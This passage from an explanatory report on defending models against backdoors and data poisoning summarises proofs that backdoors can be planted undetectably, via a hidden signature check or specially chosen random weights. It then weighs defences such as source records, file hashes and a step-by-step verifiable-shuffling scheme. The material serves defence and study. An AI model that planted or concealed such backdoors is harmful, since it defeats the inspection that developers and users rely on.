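If common assumptions in cryptography are correct, no practical test can detect certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this with two constructions.

The first adds a hidden check to a classifier. The check looks for a digital signature in small details of the input and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. An inspector who can submit inputs but cannot see inside the model cannot feasibly find one on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. An inspector with access to the parameters might still notice the check.

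The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies only to certain simple models in which one layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker trains the model correctly on clean data but chooses those random numbers in a special way. The proof for one of these models assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to modern encryption methods, has no efficient solution.

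In both cases the attacker controls the training process, so the proofs do not show that planted web pages could create such a backdoor in a language model. They do show that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. The second proof is also a reason to check where the random numbers used in training came from.

### Records of origin, hashes and verifiable shuffling

Other precautions make it harder to tamper with training data unnoticed. Each deals with a different kind of tampering:

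| Precaution | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where each document came from | Use of sources the developer has rejected, and continued use of a source after someone discovers poison in it | Planted text on a trusted site |
| Hashes of downloaded files | Changes made after the maintainers recorded the hash | Files that were harmful from the start |
| Verifiable shuffling | Attacks that choose the order of training examples | Planted documents in any order |

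Records of where training data came from let a developer prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight, as Hu and colleagues suggest. They are most useful after the developer discovers an attack and needs to find every document from the same source. But a developer who knows that a comment came from a respected newspaper's website still knows little about who wrote it.

A developer who keeps a fixed copy of the data can record the hashes once and check them before each training run. This avoids the false rejections that Carlini and colleagues found with images downloaded from the live web.

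Verifiable shuffling would let a developer prove that nobody chose the order of the data. One way to do it is as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the complete corpus.
2. A public service then issues a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. A published program uses this number to determine the order of the examples.
4. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records a hash of each batch.

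An auditor can recompute the order and repeat some of the training steps between checkpoints. This requires access to the data, and small differences between processors can make the steps hard to repeat exactly. Levine and Feizi avoided the problem of order in their much smaller experiments by sorting the examples before training and fixing the random seeds. Differential privacy guarantees such as VaultGemma's also assume that the program really draws its batches at random.

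Open projects such as Pythia and Olmo 3 already publish some of the necessary records, but this is not verifiable shuffling because the developers chose the random seeds themselves.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations to track where their data comes from, verify it with hashes and digitally sign trusted versions. Reese and colleagues also recommend sourcing data carefully, checking a model's origin, and filtering and monitoring while the model is in use. Neither document measures how much these precautions reduce the success of attacks. The TrojAI programme did not test methods for finding poisoned data in a corpus, because it focused on organisations that receive a finished model and cannot see its training data.
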